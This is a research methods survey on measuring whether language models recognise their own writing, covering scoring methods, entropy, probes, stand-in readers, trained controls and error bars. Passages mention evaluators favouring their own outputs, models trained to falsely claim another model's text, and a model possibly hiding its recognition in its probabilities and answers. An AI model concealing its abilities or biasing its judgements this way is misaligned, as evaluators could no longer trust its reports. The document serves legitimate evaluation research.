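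To fix this, they begin the model's reply for it with a phrase such as "my answer is:" and measure the next token. This raised eight open models' average accuracy across 14 benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. A self-recognition test could use the same method, but the phrase becomes part of the question. "I wrote response number" is harmless when the evaluator must pick one of two texts. When the evaluator judges a single text, the phrase could change how readily it claims that text as its own, so the phrase needs the same testing as any other wording.

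The mismatch still appears in more recent work. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) used both measures in an experiment on how models choose between options. The two measures agreed in direction in six comparisons of one kind but diverged in four of six comparisons of another. A simple safeguard is to collect full replies for a sample of the texts and report how often the written answer matches the first-token choice.

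### Models that reason, and models that hide their probabilities

When a model reasons before answering, the first token of its reply doesn't show which answer it chose. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason about science questions, then scored the first character of each reply. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the models finished reasoning and then chose a letter after the added text "Final answer:", accuracy was 80.8%.

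Measuring the probability after the reasoning is possible but less informative, because by then the model usually puts most of the probability on one answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models rate responses on a nine-point scale. With the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's probability distribution over ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

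Having the model reason before giving a rating reduced the advantage of using probabilities. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with human preferences 72.2% of the time when Wang, Zhang and Choi used its most probable rating, and 79.3% when they used the average of its ratings weighted by probability. With reasoning, the figures were 69.6% and 72.7%. The task was to judge quality, but reasoning should have the same effect on judgements of authorship if it leads the evaluator to put nearly all its probability on one answer.

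The uncertainty then lies mostly in which reasoning the model happens to produce:

P(Yes) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(Yes after that reasoning)

The sum covers every line of reasoning the model could write, so researchers can't calculate it directly. They can estimate it by asking the question many times and counting how often the model gives each answer. This requires only written answers, so it also works when a company withholds probabilities.

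Most of the strongest commercial models now appear to withhold token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude through OpenAI's software, lists them as always empty. A post in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. A user's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Forum posts are weak evidence, and companies can change their policies. But researchers probably can't repeat the probability-based tests of 2024 on today's best models, so changes in published scores since then may partly result from different scoring methods.

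When one answer is rare, repeated sampling takes many samples. In the example with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, ten samples per text would produce no "yes" for either text in 60% of pairs. With ties counted as half, the perfect ranking would appear to score 62%. With 100 samples per text, it would appear to score 92%. Anthropic's interface returns one answer per request, so 100 samples take 100 requests. For Anthropic's newer models, the interface also rejects temperatures below 1, which would make the choice of words less random, so a single answer from these models is always a random draw.

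Asking the evaluator to state its confidence takes fewer requests. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested how well stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers predicted whether three reasoning models had answered correctly. Combining the two signals with two samples per question worked better than using either alone with many more samples. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on authorship questions.

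A model's stated confidence can be far from its accuracy. On a hard test with ten options per question, the five small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. Overstated confidence doesn't affect how texts are ranked if the overstatement is equal for all of them. But if a model answers "95%" for every text, all the texts tie and can't be ranked.

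### How predictable the text is to the evaluator

A model can also provide evidence about authorship without answering a question. As it reads, it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Perplexity* summarises how surprising the actual text was:

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | everything before it)]

The sum covers the T tokens of the text. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model was before seeing the next token:

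entropy = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

This sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whichever token comes next. The surprise is 0.11 nats if the first token comes next and 2.30 nats if the second does.

A model tends to assign low perplexity to its own text partly because it sampled that text from its own probabilities. The average surprisal of such text under the model equals the model's entropy. The average surprisal of another model's text is the other model's entropy plus a non-negative penalty for the difference between the two models. The model's own text therefore has lower perplexity unless the other model's entropy is lower by at least the penalty. The same would be true of a crude program that predicts each word from the previous one, so low perplexity isn't evidence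 of self-knowledge.

The entropy result from the first section is less automatic. Each of the five chat models that G. and Lindsey tested had its lowest entropy on its own answers to a shared set of 20 prompts. Differences in how predictably the models write can't explain this, because the most predictable writer's answers would then have the lowest entropy in all five models. If each model's lowest-entropy source were picked at random from the five, every model would match with its own answers only once in 3,125 times.

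The effect grew with model size, from about zero in models with around two billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with around 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap when given the same answers, but the chat version, not the base model, had written them.

A comparison of successive versions of OLMo 3 32B avoids this problem, because each version read its own text. The base model again showed essentially no effect. After training on example replies, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when the text was in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy elsewhere. After further training on preferences between replies, its entropy was lower on its own text in every presentation. A researcher who measured entropy only on quoted text could therefore have concluded that the intermediate version had no implicit recognition.

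G. and Lindsey describe a model's lower entropy on its own text as implicit recognition, but part of this effect may not require a representation of authorship. When they added an unlikely token to a text, the model's predictions about what came next became more uncertain. Changing the model's internal representation of surprise had a similar result. So entropy may be lower on the model's own text because the text keeps matching its predictions. Memorised text also produces low entropy. A useful control would compare the model's own texts with texts by others to which it assigns equal probability. If entropy were still lower on its own texts, surprise alone couldn't explain the effect.

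### Why a model's answers may not use this information

An evaluator could recognise its own writing quite well by claiming whichever text has the lower perplexity, meaning the text whose tokens it assigns higher probability on average. Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether Llama 3 8B Instruct did this in paired tests. For each pair, they divided the perplexity of the model's own text by that of the other text, and compared this ratio with how much more strongly the model claimed its own text than the other. If the model relied on perplexity, the ratio and the strength of the claim would be clearly negatively correlated.

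| Texts | Comparison source | Own text less surprising | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | Humans | 99% of pairs | −0.04 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Humans | 80% | 0.04 |
| BBC summaries | Humans | 54% | −0.01 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Claude 2 | 88% | 0.08 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | GPT-4 | 65% | 0.08 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Llama 2 13B | 46% | 0.09 |

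The correlations were all close to zero, with a maximum of 0.16, and most were positive, which is the wrong direction. Correlation alone could miss a model that simply chose the less surprising text, regardless of the size of the difference. But such a model would have ranked 99% of the continuations correctly, and this one ranked only 65.8% correctly in the individual format. Perplexity would also not have helped the model tell its own summaries from Llama 2 13B's, which were slightly less surprising to it.

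G. and Lindsey offer an explanation based on an experiment with Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to "think of a food" and explain why it is interesting, but began the model's reply with "Haggis is". After finishing the reply, the model had to say whether someone else had supplied the opening. In five subject areas where it usually noticed the supplied opening, it gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

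They then replaced the model's stored internal activity for the question with its activity for a question that really was about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. This worked even when they made the replacement after the reply was complete, just before the verdict. The model was evidently comparing the reply with a stored record of what it had intended to say.

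To see whether this comparison used surprise, they split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part within the model's representations of surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while the rest reproduced the full effect. So the explicit report relied on a different mechanism from the implicit effect, which would explain why Llama 3 8B's answers did not depend on perplexity.

The explanation needs more support, because the experiment used one model and its questions were about interference with a reply in progress. In an ordinary self-recognition test, the model reads the text in a new conversation and has no record of what it intended to say, so it can't make the same comparison. It must judge authorship there by a third mechanism, or at least by a variant that nobody has identified. The finding does establish that low entropy on a model's own text and correct answers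 about authorship can't be substituted for each other.

### Probes and planted signals

*LLM Self-Recognition* used a linear probe to distinguish four models' summaries of about 8,000 news articles from human ones, based on one layer's activity averaged over all the tokens. When the model was also given the article and instructions, the AUROC was at least 99.8% for the probe and at least 97.1% for perplexity. With the summary alone, the probe's AUROC was still at least 98.6%, but perplexity's fell to between 32.3% and 52.3%.

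Calculating perplexity therefore requires the original prompt, because even an ordinary summary may be hard to predict without it. The 32.3% came from Ministral 3 8B, which assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. According to the study, the model may have seen some of the human summaries in training. Old public datasets are a risky source of comparison texts for any score based on predictability.

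The probe's near-perfect result shows that the model's activity contains information about who wrote the text, but not that the model uses it. Because all the comparison texts were by humans, the probe may only be distinguishing machine-written text from human-written text. A control would train the same kind of probe on a different model's activity as it reads the same summaries. If that probe did equally well, the result would reflect how models represent text in general. A successful probe is not surprising, because Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify, from the text alone, which of several models had written it.

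Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence that the model uses the information. Ackerman and Panickssery identified a direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct's activity associated with claiming authorship. When they removed it, the share of texts the model claimed fell from about 50% to under 30%, while its answers to unrelated questions didn't change. Activity in this direction differed between the model's own texts and other texts in both the chat model and the base model, but it was related to the answers only in the chat model, with absolute correlations of 0.11 to 0.14. A probe could therefore have succeeded on either model, although only the chat model was using the information.

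*LLM Self-Recognition* reports a second experiment on a different question. While a model wrote, the researchers added a fixed random pattern to its internal activity at every token. They then fed the finished text back into the model without the pattern and trained a classifier to tell which of two patterns had influenced the writing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score on whole texts was 99.1%.

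This is a watermark, a signal planted in a text so that it can be traced later. The same model wrote both groups of texts, and nobody asked it who wrote them, so the result doesn't show whether a model can recognise its ordinary writing. It does suggest a possible confound, because Anthropic's documentation indicates that Claude's text can carry a watermark. A classifier, or conceivably an evaluator, might use that signal to identify Claude's texts.

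### Matching the score to the purpose

For a model that grades essays or reviews code, the right score is the written answer under the settings used in practice, because if an answer probability never changes the output, the model can't report it and users can't act on it. If the concern is that the model might favour its own work, the researcher should measure the grades directly, since the model could prefer text for its low perplexity without judging who wrote it. G. and Lindsey cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who attribute much of models' preference for their own text to low perplexity.

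The best way to test whether a reluctant model has an ability that its answers don't show is to rank texts by P(Yes) or use the difference in log-odds. For closed models, repeated sampling can substitute for these measures. A model trained to hide its recognition could distort its probabilities as well as its answers. In that case, entropy and probes are more useful, though a positive result shows only that the information was available.

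A comparison of several models should use a score available for all of them, which now usually means written answers. Scoring open models by probability and closed models by written answers could reverse their ranking, as the example of the evaluator with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 shows. Researchers should choose the main score before seeing the results, for the same reason as with wordings, and keep the raw answers and probabilities so that others can calculate the other scores.

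## Control conditions, error bars and a complete worked test

An evaluator can succeed on even a carefully balanced test without any knowledge of itself, or fail without having had a fair chance to succeed. Researchers can check a success by giving the same test to a stand-in reader, and a failure by running a positive control. The differences in both comparisons are often only a few percentage points, so they need correct error bars.

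### Stand-in readers

A *stand-in reader* is a different model that reads the same texts and tries to identify which one the evaluator wrote. If Claude correctly identifies its own text in 80% of pairs, and Gemini correctly identifies Claude's text in 80% of the same pairs, Claude's success requires no self-knowledge. Claude may still have some, but the test provides no evidence of it.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) defend this standard with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a model's report about itself as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same amount of computation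 or less.

In their code test, Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to find their own programs. They also gave outside models the names of both authors and asked which program a given author had written. The table compares each author with the best outside model they tried on the same kind of pair, and with the best simple rule, such as "pick the longer program".

| Program to find | Other program in the pair | Author | Best outside reader | Best simple rule |
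|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5's | DeepSeek-V3's | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3's | Claude Haiku 4.5's | 31.0% | 69.0% | 89.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's | GPT-5's | 31.5% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's | GPT-5's | 50.0% | 76.2% | 52.9% |

An outside model nearly matched Claude Haiku's 83.9% and the length rule beat it, so that score is weak evidence of self-recognition. In the other three rows, the outside model found the program far more often than its author did. The comparison somewhat favours the outside models because they knew both candidates' names. GPT-5.3-Codex, which read GPT-5's programs, is also closely related to GPT-5. Still, nothing in these rows suggests that authors have an advantage.

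A low score from a stand-in reader doesn't show that only the author can recognise the text. GPT-5.3-Codex picked out Claude Opus 4.6's program in only 7.8% of pairs where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the other program. Guessing would give 50%, so it could evidently tell the two models' programs apart, but it attributed the ones with built-in documentation to Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 includes such documentation in 98% of its programs, but Opus included it in only 7 of 257.

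Asking about each author in turn exposes this kind of error. In 68.1% of the Opus pairs, GPT-5.3-Codex gave two compatible answers that were both wrong, so it told the styles apart but reversed the names. In 90% of the pairs by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash instead picked the same program whichever author the question named, so it wasn't using the name.

The order of the names matters too. In an early version of the prompt, Barkhordar and Thapa listed the names in the same order as the programs, and most of the outside models scored between 86% and 99% from that cue alone.

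A good stand-in is at least as capable as the evaluator and familiar with its writing style. For texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the strongest current models qualify. Desai and colleagues found that three of them describe each company's style in largely the same way, and that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the company behind two models released after it. But these models rarely name the exact version, so the question should be which company's model wrote the text, and the comparison text should come from a different company's model.

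If the evaluator is too new or obscure for other models to know, researchers can give the stand-in labelled samples of the evaluator's writing, much as Li and colleagues do in their matching task. They should then give the evaluator the same samples, or the two will have different information.

Some published data already include judgements from stand-in readers. In the naming task by Bai and colleagues, all ten models judged every text. These data could therefore be used to test whether Claude attributes its own texts to Claude more often than GPT-5 does, after adjusting for how often each model names Claude overall.

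Research suggests that it is hard for a model to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, an outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) predicted the model's behaviour with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the model itself.

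Blandfort and Pawar also tried replacing "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". When models could see the exact test items, their answers to this generic question predicted their behaviour at least as well as their answers about themselves (0.28 for the generic question and 0.24 for the original). A self-recognition test could use the same control by asking the evaluator which text a capable AI assistant would have written. If the evaluator picks the same text for both questions, its answer to the original may not have been about itself.

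### Finding edits in one's own story

Tests that ask a model to find changes to its own text especially need a stand-in reader. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, then had the same model or another one change part of it. They then asked the model that wrote the story which part had changed. Across six models and 36,000 stories, models found the edit more often than chance, but their success varied widely between pairs of models. Edits were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

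An author can find the edit without knowing its own style, because the rest of the story is a long sample of that style. Any careful reader can look for the passage that doesn't fit. The edit may also contradict an earlier detail or interrupt the plot.

A stand-in reader, a model that didn't write the stories, would get the same edited stories and the same question. If stand-in readers find the edits as often as the author does, the test measures how well models detect breaks in a text. If authors do better across many combinations of author and editor, they must be using something that outsiders lack. The abstract by Zhu and colleagues mentions only the story's author as evaluator. The results it reports support the claim that models can find edits in their own stories, but not that they do so by recognising themselves.

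The control would also help to explain an asymmetry that Zhu and colleagues report, in which one model finds a second model's edits more easily than the second finds the first's. If outside readers show the same asymmetry, it comes from the texts, perhaps because one model's style stands out more. Another check is to have the model that wrote the original text edit it in a new conversation. These edits match the model's style but can still break the flow, so its success at finding them shows how well it can do by noticing breaks alone.

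### Models trained to pass

A proxy comparison by Song and colleagues illustrates the need for another control. Four models wrote sentences at different temperatures (levels of randomness), then judged whether each sentence's temperature was high or low. They did no better on their own sentences than on other models', and no better than guessing on either. When both scores are at chance, the comparison can't reveal an advantage, because the task may have been too hard.

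A *positive control* is a model that should pass the test because researchers have trained it to recognise its own text. The outside classifier described earlier shows that the texts differ. A trained copy of the evaluator also goes through the same prompt, answer format and scoring as the original, so its success shows that the test can detect recognition.

Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 at first couldn't distinguish its own summaries from other models'. After training on pairs from 500 articles, its accuracy passed 90%, so the test itself can't explain the original failure. Training on one of the two news datasets also improved recognition on the other.

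They also trained copies on unrelated tasks, including judging length, counting vowels, always answering "1" and answering at random. These copies show what training does apart from teaching recognition, and can also reveal faults in the scoring. For example, a copy that always answers "1" should score exactly 50% when every pair appears in both orders.

A trained copy can pass by learning a shortcut. If its own texts are usually longer, it may learn from 500 examples only to pick the longer text. Researchers should therefore test it on new prompts, on texts of equal length and on other kinds of text. In Laubrock's study of human and AI authorship, training a model on correctly labelled news texts made its answers about chat messages systematically wrong.

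St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models with only 100 examples of each kind of text, 20 of which they held back for validation. Training on one format or presentation generally improved accuracy on the others. Training could also change how the models ranked answers. After training on pairs of chat replies, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers to a standard set of instructions 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

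They then trained two of the models to claim another model's text as their own. This false recognition also carried over to other formats, and the models' preferences shifted towards the model whose text they claimed. After this training, Qwen ranked the answers of GPT-OSS 120B 0.33 places higher. This shift was smaller than GPT-OSS 20B's shift towards Qwen, described earlier.

Training can therefore teach a model to label a style "mine", whether or not the model writes in that style. A trained model's success shows that the test works, but it isn't evidence that the model could recognise its own style before training. To test for that earlier ability, researchers could train one copy of the model to label its own texts "mine" and another to label a different model's texts "mine", using sets of texts that a classifier can identify equally well. If the first copy needs far fewer examples,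 the model could probably already recognise its own style to some extent.

A study can also combine the two controls by training the stand-in on the same labelled data as the evaluator. *Looking Inward* (2024) used this design to study how well models predict their own behaviour. A model trained on facts about itself predicted new facts about itself better than a stronger model trained on the same facts, which suggests that the first model had information the stronger one lacked. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Neither study tested whether models recognise their own text, but the design would work for that too.

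Researchers can also run a null test, in which there is nothing to recognise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. In a self-recognition test, the evaluator would see two of its own responses to one prompt, one of them passed through the same files and software as the comparison texts. A score clearly different from 50% would show that the processing had left a cue, such as a hidden tag.

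### Error bars for related answers

The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary if researchers repeated the test with new prompts. For an accuracy p over n answers, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p) / n). This assumes the answers are independent, which they rarely are in a self-recognition test.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for answers that come in related groups, or clusters:

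clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different answers in the same cluster, s̄ is the average of all scores, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If they are always right or wrong together, each cluster counts as a single observation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

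The two orders of a pair form a small cluster. To allow for this, researchers can score each pair as 1, ½ or 0, depending on how many of its two answers are right. If r is the share of pairs in which the evaluator switches to the other text after the swap, the standard error over n pairs is:

SE = √[(p(1 − p) − r/4) / n]

An evaluator's 800 answers on 400 pairs are equivalent to 400 independent results if it never switches, and to 800 if it switches as often as independent answers would.

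Strong position bias makes the standard error even smaller. An evaluator that averages 50% and switches in 89% of pairs has a standard error of only 0.8 points over 400 pairs. But the score is stable because position bias keeps it near 50%, so the small error bar doesn't mean the test measured recognition precisely.

All the texts from one prompt form a larger cluster. If the evaluator's answer to a prompt is unusually distinctive, the evaluator may recognise it in every comparison. With four comparison models and two presentation orders, one prompt then produces eight related results.

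A simple remedy is the cluster bootstrap. Researchers draw whole prompts at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Laubrock draws source texts this way, keeping each one together with everything derived from it, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes the method. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

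Results that share a comparison model are also related, and adding more prompts doesn't fix this. Suppose an evaluator scores 57%, 49%, 62%, 51% and 56% against five equally strong models, with 400 pairs for each. The average is 55%. If all 2,000 pairs are independent, that is 4.5 standard errors above chance. But if the five models are treated as a sample of equally strong models in general, the variation between their scores puts the average only 2.2 standard errors above chance. With just five models, that isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

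St. Amand and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals around their equal-strength estimates are too narrow because they ignore shared generators. Barkhordar and Thapa treat their correlation between length and accuracy as descriptive because the same evaluators and tasks appear in many of the results. A mixed-effects model can estimate the effects of such shared factors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one with a separate shift for each cluster of questions. A self-recognition study could add a shift for each generator, although it would need more than a handful of generators to estimate how much those shifts vary.

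When an evaluator and a stand-in read the same pairs, shared difficulty can make the comparison more precise. Miller gives this formula for the standard error of the gap between two readers, A and B:

SE of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation is between the two readers' scores on each pair. If both tend to succeed on the same pairs, the standard error of the gap shrinks.

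### A complete worked test

The following test and all its numbers are invented. An evaluator tries to pick out its own text from pairs in which the other text comes from one of four comparison sources. Each source has 400 pairs, each from a different prompt, and every pair appears in both orders.

| Comparison source | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Humans | 94% |
| A weaker model | 80% |
| An equally strong model | 57% |
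| A stronger model | 41% |

The pooled accuracy is 68%. On this mix, an evaluator that could only detect machine-written text, but did so perfectly, would average 62.5%. The pooled score can't show how well the evaluator recognises its own outputs, because much of it could come from detecting machine-written text.

Accuracy is 59% without the human texts, so the evaluator is doing more than detecting machine-written text. This doesn't show whether it recognises its own outputs, because the 59% is an average of three very different results.

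Accuracy falls steadily as the other model gets stronger, as the quality heuristic predicts. The 41% is about 3.6 standard errors below chance, so the evaluator tends to claim the stronger model's text as its own rather than guessing. Neither the 80% nor the 41% is therefore good evidence about self-recognition. The 57% is the most useful result because the two models are equally strong overall, although their texts may still differ in length or formatting.

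The 400 pairs with the equal model produced 800 answers. If all 800 were independent, 57% would be 4.0 standard errors above chance. If the answers in the two orders always agreed, there would be only 400 independent results, and 57% would be 2.8 standard errors above chance. If the evaluator switched texts in 30% of pairs, the formula above would give 3.4 standard errors. In all three cases, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 57%.

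That conclusion depends on the 400 pairs coming from 400 different prompts. If they had come from 100 prompts, with four pairs each, and the four results for each prompt had always agreed, 57% would be only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

A stand-in reader then looks for the evaluator's text in the same pairs and succeeds 54% of the time. This is 1.6 standard errors above chance if each pair counts once, so the stand-in's score isn't statistically significant, although the evaluator's is. This difference in significance doesn't show that the evaluator has special knowledge, because that depends on the gap between the two scores. The gap is 3 points, with a standard error of 3.5 points if the two samples are treated as unpaired.

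Since both readers saw the same pairs, the paired formula is better. But a gap of 3 points would be statistically significant only if the correlation between their scores exceeded about 0.81. The test provides no good evidence of self-knowledge, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the unpaired 95% interval for the gap runs from −4 to 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, the researchers would need about 4,300 pairs if the readers' scores were uncorrelated, or about 2,150 if the correlation were 0.5.

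Finally, suppose a copy of the evaluator trained to recognise its own text scores 91% against the equally strong model on new prompts. This would show that the texts differ and that the test can detect recognition, so neither indistinguishable texts nor an insensitive test would explain the untrained evaluator's low score. The untrained evaluator can pick its own text over this one model's slightly more often than chance, but an outside reader might do just as well.

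### Checklist

The left column is for running a test. The right column is for judging a published test that omits the step.

| What to do | What its absence means |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the claim is that the model can identify its text by any cue or that it knows its own style, and define "own" as the exact model, family or company. | A high score may support only the weaker claim. |
| Compare the evaluator with several other models, including equally strong ones, and report each separately from human texts. | The average may reflect detection of machine-written text or differences in quality. |
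| Check the exact texts for names, refusals, formatting and hidden tags. Report how well simple rules such as "pick the longer text" do on the same pairs, and exclude identical pairs. | A surface cue could explain the score. |
| Fix the question's wording in advance, or choose it on separate prompts, and report every version. | The best of many wordings can look significant by luck. |
| Show each pair in both orders, and report accuracy for each order and how often the evaluator switches texts. Randomise the order of any author names separately. | A score near 50% may hide position bias, and a high one may come from the order of the names. |
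| For single texts, use equal numbers of own and comparison texts, tell the evaluator, and report the hit rate and false-alarm rate. | Accuracy may mostly measure readiness to claim authorship. |
| Choose the main score in advance, and count refusals and unclear answers separately. | The scoring method may have decided the result. |
| Give the same texts to a capable stand-in reader, and ask about each author in turn. | Success isn't evidence of self-knowledge. |
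| Train a copy of the evaluator to recognise its text and test it on new prompts. Run a null test with two texts by the same model. | A failure may be the test's fault, and a success may come from a processing error. |
| Calculate error bars from whole prompts, compare readers on the same pairs, and correct for the number of comparisons. | The result may be much less certain than it looks. |
| Use enough prompts to detect the smallest difference that matters, and enough generators to support any general claim. | "No significant difference" may mean only that the test was too small, and a result against one model may not hold for others. |
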